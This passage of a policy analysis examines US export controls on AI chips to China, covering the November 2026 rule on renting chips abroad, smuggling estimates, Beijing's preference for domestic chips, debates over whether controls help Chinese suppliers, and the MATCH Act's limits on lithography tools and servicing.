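*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s*

For chips that can also do 4-bit arithmetic, TPP uses whichever precision gives the higher score. A rack of 72 Blackwell B300s scores roughly 4 million, so the threshold equals about three racks. China Telecom used the equivalent of about 6,600 H100s to train its model, nearly nine times the threshold. A developer could still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected data centres, which would be good enough to run finished models but not to train a large one.

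The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. Another part of the rule makes it harder for some foreign chip designers to have advanced chips made at factories such as TSMC's, which should make a repeat of the Sophgo affair less likely.

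Press accounts disagree about the dates and the scope. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says the rule takes effect in 90 days, while Johnson describes it as covering data centres in countries under an arms embargo. In the rule itself, the embargo applies to the customer's home country, and the dates are:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | The department releases the text |
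| 19 November 2026 | The rule is published and takes effect |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days end for data centres that were already serving Chinese companies to get a licence |

The rule's effect on renting is still uncertain, partly because the bureau will decide applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal. The bureau said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. McGuire, quoted by TechSpot, takes this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end", and the same department will now decide who gets a licence.

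Commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts or products a user sees, are also exempt. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, would presumably qualify for some of its overseas data centres. The same chips can train a language model, so the exemption depends on companies honestly reporting how they use the chips and on inspectors being able to check.

The penalty for existing data centres may also be weak. Those that keep operating without a licence "face future export restrictions", which matters little to an operator that already can't buy more chips. Nvidia put Megaspeed, for example, on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may challenge them.

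The rule controls exports, so it does not appear to cover chips in data centres inside the United States. A group of senators had asked the department on 12 November to deal with American subsidiaries of Chinese companies as well. On 20 November Trump went further than the rule, saying "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", but he had not yet briefed officials on any such policy.

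### Smuggled chips

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers have brought in about ten times as much computing power as the licensed H200 trade. SemiAnalysis's data imply roughly 750,000 restricted Nvidia chips, which would provide about 750,000 H100e if they were all H100s or H200s, and about 1.7 million if they were all early Blackwells. Those totals would fall in the upper half of Epoch AI's range or slightly above it.

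Both organisations infer these totals from indirect evidence, because sellers hide the trade and prosecutors know only about the cases they catch. The boundary between renting and smuggling is also unclear. American investigators began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 after identifying possible diversion of chips, and some of the chips it bought may have gone to China. Any that did would belong in the smuggled total, and counting them as rented too would overstate China's supply. The Justice Department, which now leads the criminal investigation, has not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing.

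The amount of smuggling in 2026 is harder to estimate. The Next Web reports that in July Nvidia cut more than half of its Asian customers from an internal list of approved buyers, which should make it harder to buy through front companies. But a shortage in China and a halt to legal H200 sales both raise the price of smuggled chips.

### Why Beijing discourages imports

American chips would help Chinese AI developers immediately, but Beijing also wants those developers to buy from Huawei and Cambricon. The obvious drawback of imports, lost orders for Chinese chipmakers, was small in 2026 because Huawei could not make enough Ascend chips to meet demand. An imported H200 would mostly have added to China's computing power instead of replacing a Chinese chip.

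Imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers later, because developers who can get Nvidia chips do less to help Huawei improve its software. Chinese chipmakers would also have less to invest. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst whom Chen quotes, argues that income from chips for running models can pay for developing better ones for training. Plentiful imports would also push down Chinese chipmakers' prices. Beijing already makes public bodies favour Chinese products, and limiting imports extends some of that pressure to private companies.

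Beijing refused the H20, and when Washington offered a chip more than six times as powerful, Beijing still held back most purchases. This counts against the simplest version of McGuire's view, in December 2025, that refusing the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell, but a real preference for Chinese chips explains its behaviour at least as well.

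The deliveries that got through look like a compromise. Ten thousand H200s have about 50% more computing power than the cluster China Telecom used, so each company received enough chips to train a serious model but far too few to serve hundreds of millions of users. If this was deliberate, the aim was probably to let leading developers train on Nvidia chips while Huawei kept most of the growing market for running models.

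Renting abroad also suited Beijing, because it gave Chinese developers American computing power without filling data centres in China with American hardware. If the November rule works, Beijing will lose that option and will have to choose more often between helping its developers and helping its chipmakers.

Because of Beijing's caution, about 800,000 approved chips had not arrived. They would have added nearly as much computing power as China gained from Huawei in 2026. But Washington changed its policy several times in less than two years, and Nvidia stopped shipping within months of the first deliveries. A company that had planned its data centres around the H200 would now be looking for another supplier.

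## Do export controls slow China's chip industry or speed it up?

When Beijing held back most of the H200s that Washington had approved, it gave up computing power in 2026 to protect Chinese chipmakers in later years. The debate over American export controls is mostly about the same trade-off. McGuire and Epoch AI stress how much computing power China has lost because of the controls. Analysts at the think tank CSIS, Chinese investors and Nvidia's chief executive stress that the controls push Chinese companies to make and buy their own chips and tools.

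### What the controls have cost China

McGuire calls Huawei "evidence that the controls are working". Without EUV machines, SMIC makes AI chips on 7-nanometre processes, a generation that Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. In December 2025 McGuire estimated that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap would reach 17 times by late 2027. Huawei's faster schedule roughly halves the 2027 gap to eight or nine times, which is still wider than in 2025. McGuire adds that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would produce less than half of Nvidia's computing power.

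High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei now, but Epoch AI expects China to have much more of it by 2030, and the weakness of Huawei's chips to matter more. It thinks those chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030, because Nvidia is using the same design methods on denser manufacturing processes that Huawei cannot get.

Some of these weaknesses predate the controls. CXMT had never made HBM, and SMIC was behind TSMC long before 2022. But a Chinese company could once make up for a weak local supplier by importing, and the controls have made that much harder.

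### The case that controls helped Chinese suppliers

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* accepts that the controls have kept China from making chips more advanced than 7 nanometres, but argues that their main effect has been to get Chinese companies to use Chinese equipment and products.

Beijing had the ambition and the money well before the 2022 export controls. The first phase of the Big Fund dates from 2014, and around the same time the government set a target of making 70% of the country's chips at home by the end of 2025. CSIS puts public funding for the effort at about $150 billion. Yet domestic chips met only about 30% of demand in 2025. Chinese suppliers lacked customers because foreign products were better. After 2022, a chipmaker that might lose its American tools had its own reasons to try Chinese ones.

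Tool purchases fit this account. After seven years of heavy state support, Chinese toolmakers had 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened. Even if they had started from zero in 2014, their share had grown by about two percentage points a year. It then grew by five or six points a year, reaching 35% by 2025. The former Naura employee described the same change, saying that SMIC gave Chinese toolmakers no real chance until 2023.

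The largest jump, from 25% to 35%, came in 2025, when officials began to require that half of the tools in new factories be Chinese. So the direct cause was partly a Chinese rule. But Beijing could have imposed that rule at any time since 2014, and the export controls probably made both officials and chipmakers more willing to accept worse machines.

CSIS also reports that China's output of integrated circuits fell 9.8% in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls". This is poor evidence for either side, because the controls came in October, after more than nine months of that year's production.

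Chinese investors expect each new restriction to help local suppliers. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reports that shares in packaging, memory and toolmaking companies surged after the November rule on renting chips abroad. The brokerage Orient Securities said leading Chinese AI developers planned to adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster in response to the rule. Zhao Xi, an investment director in Shanghai, cited market expectations that monthly capacity for Huawei's newest chips could rise from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand.

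Extra demand alone cannot raise output to 300,000 Ascend 950s a month, because Huawei was already selling everything it could make. At the yields estimated earlier, that many chips would need 15,000 to 26,000 logic wafers a month, about as much as China's entire advanced capacity in early 2026.

### Lost sales abroad

Foreign suppliers lose sales when China cannot or will not buy from them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said of the company's market share, "In China, we have now dropped to zero", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. An earlier CSIS study found that many American toolmakers' sales to China were still growing each year, but were much lower than they would have been if Chinese chipmakers had not been designing their factories to avoid American tools.

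Lower sales to China can leave foreign firms with less to spend on research. This was of little concern in 2026, because strong demand elsewhere kept Nvidia and ASML growing even as their sales to China fell, but it would matter more in a slump.

### How both claims can be true

The two sides use different measures. CSIS mostly looks at the share of tools and chips that are Chinese, while McGuire and Epoch AI look at computing power. A ban can raise that share while reducing computing power. Suppose a chipmaker would have bought 100 machines, 10 of them Chinese, but after a ban can get only 50, 25 of them Chinese. Chinese toolmakers sell two and a half times as many machines and their share rises from 10% to 50%, but the chipmaker has half as many machines as it would have had.

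Over a longer period, the extra orders might help Chinese industry grow faster than it otherwise would. In the next example, controls at first cut a country's yearly output to a quarter of what it would have been, but output then multiplies by 2.5 each year instead of doubling.

| Year | Output without controls | Output with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 9.8 |
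| 6 | 64 | 61 |
| 7 | 128 | 153 |

The country is behind for six years and ahead from the seventh. If controls raised growth only to 2.2 times a year, catching up would take more than 14 years. Nobody has a good estimate of how much controls raise growth, and the effect could be zero for AI chips. Chinese toolmakers have gained orders and experience, but every advanced chip made in China still depends on ASML's lithography machines.

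The value of a delay also depends on how fast AI develops in the meantime. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, another CSIS analysis, argues that the controls are primarily about AI, not semiconductors. If the next five years decide who leads in AI, the United States might gain from a delay even if it left China with a stronger chip industry. If AI develops more slowly, an independent Chinese industry in the 2030s would be a bigger disadvantage for the United States.

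### What would have happened without controls?

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) considers what would have happened if the Dutch government, under American pressure, had not blocked SMIC from receiving its first EUV machine in 2019. SMIC would probably have bought many more, and Beijing would have invested heavily to help it expand. In this scenario, SMIC would have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, well ahead of Samsung and Intel. Western companies would have invested less in their own factories because they expected SMIC to push down prices.

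This may overstate what EUV machines can do for a chipmaker. Samsung began commercial EUV production at about the same time as TSMC, but TSMC still makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. SMIC would also have needed years of practice with the machines. Even so, SMIC shipped 7-nanometre chips by 2022 without EUV, so with EUV it would very likely be at 5 nanometres or better by now.

Older chips offer a rough guide to how China's advanced chip production might have grown without export controls, because Chinese factories could buy most of the foreign tools they needed to make older chips. China's capacity for these chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025, according to CSIS, and now makes up about half of the world's total. Older chips are easier to make, so advanced chips would not have followed exactly the same path. But subsidies, eager local governments and foreign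 tools were enough to produce rapid growth without help from American controls.

Without the controls, China would also have imported far more computing power. McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese customers received 20% of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would get 4.6 million H100-equivalents (H100e), about four times as much as all Chinese designers will make that year, as implied by Epoch AI's estimates. The earlier revenue share included gaming chips, so China's share of Nvidia's AI chips could be lower, but even half as much computing power would be about twice China's own output.

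Huawei could order chips from TSMC until the United States tightened its rules in 2020. Without those rules, it would presumably still be doing so, and SMIC would lack its most important customer for 7-nanometre chips. Without export controls, China would probably have much more AI computing power and larger advanced factories, but fewer Chinese-made machines in those factories.

### Do restricted tools improve faster?

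If bans speed up Chinese toolmaking, Chinese firms should have gained most in the tools that foreign suppliers can no longer sell. The record is mixed:

| Tool | Foreign controls | Progress of Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Few | World share rose from 1.5% in 2022 to nearly 11% in 2023 |
| Bonding and packaging | Few | World share has fallen since 2019 |
| Etching | Many advanced types | World share rose from about 2% in 2019 to 11% in 2024 |
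| Deposition | Many advanced types | World share rose from 2% in 2019 to 7% in 2024 |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Many models and buyers | About five machines planned for 2026 |
| EUV lithography | Complete ban since 2019 | One prototype that had not made a working chip |

China has made the least progress where the controls are strictest, but this does not show that controls hold its toolmakers back, because Washington deliberately restricts the tools that China finds hardest to make. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) describes the targets of new legislation as "chokepoint" equipment that adversaries cannot produce themselves. China's progress in lithography would have been slow under any policy.

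The rise in polishing tools suggests that fear of future bans matters as well as the bans. Chinese chipmakers could still buy foreign polishing machines in 2023, but they had just seen how quickly Washington could cut off other equipment. A control on one tool can therefore help Chinese makers of another. Washington can't undo this effect just by lifting a restriction, because Chinese buyers would still worry that it might return.

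### Controls on memory

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* says the December 2024 controls on HBM were meant to slow China's production of its own AI chips. HBM makes up about half the cost of producing an AI chip, and governments can restrict it on its own because it is a separate part.

Now that the foreign stockpile is nearly gone, this control probably limits Huawei's short-run output of finished chips more than any other. It costs foreign suppliers little while memory is scarce worldwide. It also leaves CXMT as almost the only large supplier that Chinese AI companies can legally buy from.

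The HBM ban creates demand for a Chinese product, which should give CXMT a strong incentive to expand, although ordinary DRAM is still more profitable. But a new HBM factory would need machines that other export controls restrict, which makes that demand harder to meet.

### Controls on finished chips

A ban on finished chips immediately takes computing power away from Chinese developers and gives Huawei a protected market. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang reportedly told Congress in early December 2026 that Chinese companies should be able to buy earlier generations of American chips, so that China remains dependent on American technology (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026).

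Huang has a point about software. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, and developers who stay with Nvidia aren't improving Huawei's tools. But Beijing can refuse to become dependent, as it showed with the H200. CSIS reports that officials have told companies to avoid American chips unless absolutely necessary. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that H200 sales help Chinese developers in the short term but don't achieve the policy's stated aim.

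Huang's strategy also relies on export controls on chipmaking tools. As AI Frontiers points out, Chinese companies want so many American chips partly because SMIC cannot make enough alternatives. If China could buy EUV machines freely, Nvidia's hold on Chinese customers would weaken sooner.

Export controls have affected China's AI models less than its chips. AI Frontiers judged in mid-2025 that controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, though the controls may have made it harder to serve large numbers of users.

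### What the MATCH Act would do

Congress is considering a bill that would test several of these arguments. Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. The House version (US House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026) would work in stages.

Officials would have 60 days to list the tools that China does not make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The list would have to include every immersion DUV machine, even ASML's older models, and the tools that etch and fill the vertical connections in HBM. Washington would then ask allies to stop selling these tools anywhere in China, except to existing foreign-owned factories.

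Stricter rules would apply to factories that make advanced chips and to any site belonging to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker. Allies would have to stop selling these sites almost any item with American technology in it, and stop servicing the machines already there. Servicing includes repairs, software updates, training and remote advice.

Allies would have 150 days to comply, with one possible extension of 90 days. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to foreign tools that contain American technology, software or parts. If the president signed the original version on 31 December 2026, the dates would be:

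| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 May 2027 | The 150 days end |
| 28 August 2027 | The extension ends, if Washington grants one |
| 31 December 2031 | The law expires |

Chinese chipmakers could use the waiting period to stock up, as they did with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, and the bill acknowledges this risk. But lithography machines are harder to stockpile than memory. ASML delivers about 130 immersion machines a year, so even if it sold every one to China, buyers there could get only about 50 in 150 days.

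### Would the machines stop?

The ban on servicing would probably matter more than the ban on sales, because it would affect existing output. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, says the servicing ban could make the DUV machines that print Huawei's chips obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts expect the affected tools to be unusable within a year. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron keep staff at Chinese factories full-time to calibrate machines and replace parts.

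ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop if the foreign companies left. Most of those engineers are Chinese, and many work for Chinese subcontractors, so chipmakers could hire the same people at higher pay. Parts are a bigger problem. The lasers in a DUV machine wear out, and they come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply replacements, but it is unclear how well they would work.

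American toolmakers are barred from servicing tools in China's advanced factories, but SMIC has kept those factories running, partly with replacement parts from Naura. TrendForce notes that restrictions on equipment and spare parts still limit SMIC's growth. A broader servicing ban therefore seems more likely to reduce output gradually than to stop it suddenly. If lithography machines limit production, losing a fifth of their running time would cut output from 20,000 wafers a month to 16,000.

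The original MATCH Act bill would also hurt memory production, because it would stop CXMT from buying Japanese tools for the vertical connections in HBM. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that CXMT could still buy these tools.

### Would the act backfire?

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes critics' view that Chinese chipmakers would respond to the act by taking apart, modifying and copying the scanners they already own. There is some logic to this, since a factory that depends on ASML's engineers has good reason to leave its machines alone, and would lose that reason if the engineers were barred. IO+ adds that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in Chinese sales, not just the $1–1.5 billion in service revenue usually cited.

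The bill would also give Aishengna, the new Chinese maker of immersion machines, customers who can't buy elsewhere, which no Chinese lithography company has had. Naura gained from the same situation after 2023. Lithography is the main type of tool in which Chinese chipmakers can still choose a much better foreign product, so a full ban could speed up local development more there than in etching, where Chinese tools already sell well.

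John Moolenaar, a Republican who sponsored the bill and chairs the House committee on China, replies that Beijing will "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push foreign firms out of the market. Beijing's behaviour supports him on this. It was funding lithography long before the MATCH Act and already runs the EUV project in Shenzhen, so one more ban can't add much to its determination.

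Supporters can also point out that the original bill would cut off Chinese toolmakers from nearly all parts with American technology in them. Aishengna's machines still rely on Japanese components, so if allies enforced that provision, the bill would slow the same Chinese substitute that its other provisions encourage.

On balance, the act would probably reduce China's output of AI chips for the rest of the decade. Even if Chinese chipmakers had to buy from it, Aishengna would need years to match the speed and alignment of ASML's machines. The larger risk comes later, because the law would expire around the time that Chinese immersion machines might first be ready to mass-produce AI chips, and by then Chinese chipmakers would have had five years without a foreign alternative.

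### Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may export. People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Chinese state newspaper uses these objections to argue that the United States is alienating its allies. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that the Dutch are coordinating their response with Berlin, Paris and the European Commission. If Congress passes the bill anyway, the Dutch plan to ask the United States not to use its restrictions.

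American sponsors see the current arrangement as unfair because American toolmakers are barred from servicing advanced Chinese factories, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors are allowed to. Servicing in China can bring in as much as 25% of a company's income, according to ChinaTalk.

Allied resistance could weaken the controls in practice. ChinaTalk cites a precedent from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American firms and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the order within months. According to ChinaTalk, a repeat is less likely because the Netherlands and Japan have already accepted some American jurisdiction over chip tools and have negotiated about them for years.

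Companies could also break one country's law by obeying another's. In April 2026 China issued regulations that allow it to retaliate against foreign rules that have effects outside the issuing country's borders. IO+ says foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions could face heavy penalties, and that Beijing may further restrict exports of critical raw materials.

### The defence bill

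Supporters have attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass by the end of the year. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the move and Beijing's objections in July. By then lawmakers had eased the restrictions on one kind of etching tool. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the limits on immersion DUV machines and the 150-day deadline survived.

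In December the bill's prospects changed several times in a week. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed news on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported the chip measures for the first time. Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) quoted Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego as saying the act was too broad and might have to wait until the new year. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington to try to stop the act.

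Later on 8 December, a senior House Republican released a defence bill that included the act. McGuire said that negotiators had softened it, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The text also presses allies to stop servicing tools in Chinese chip factories, according to a South China Morning Post report that Techkoll summarises.

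The same bill would tighten controls on finished chips. McGuire says it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access to AI chips. Other provisions would give Congress power over advanced chip exports and make companies track their chips to combat smuggling. The House could vote within days, but the bill would also have to pass the Senate.
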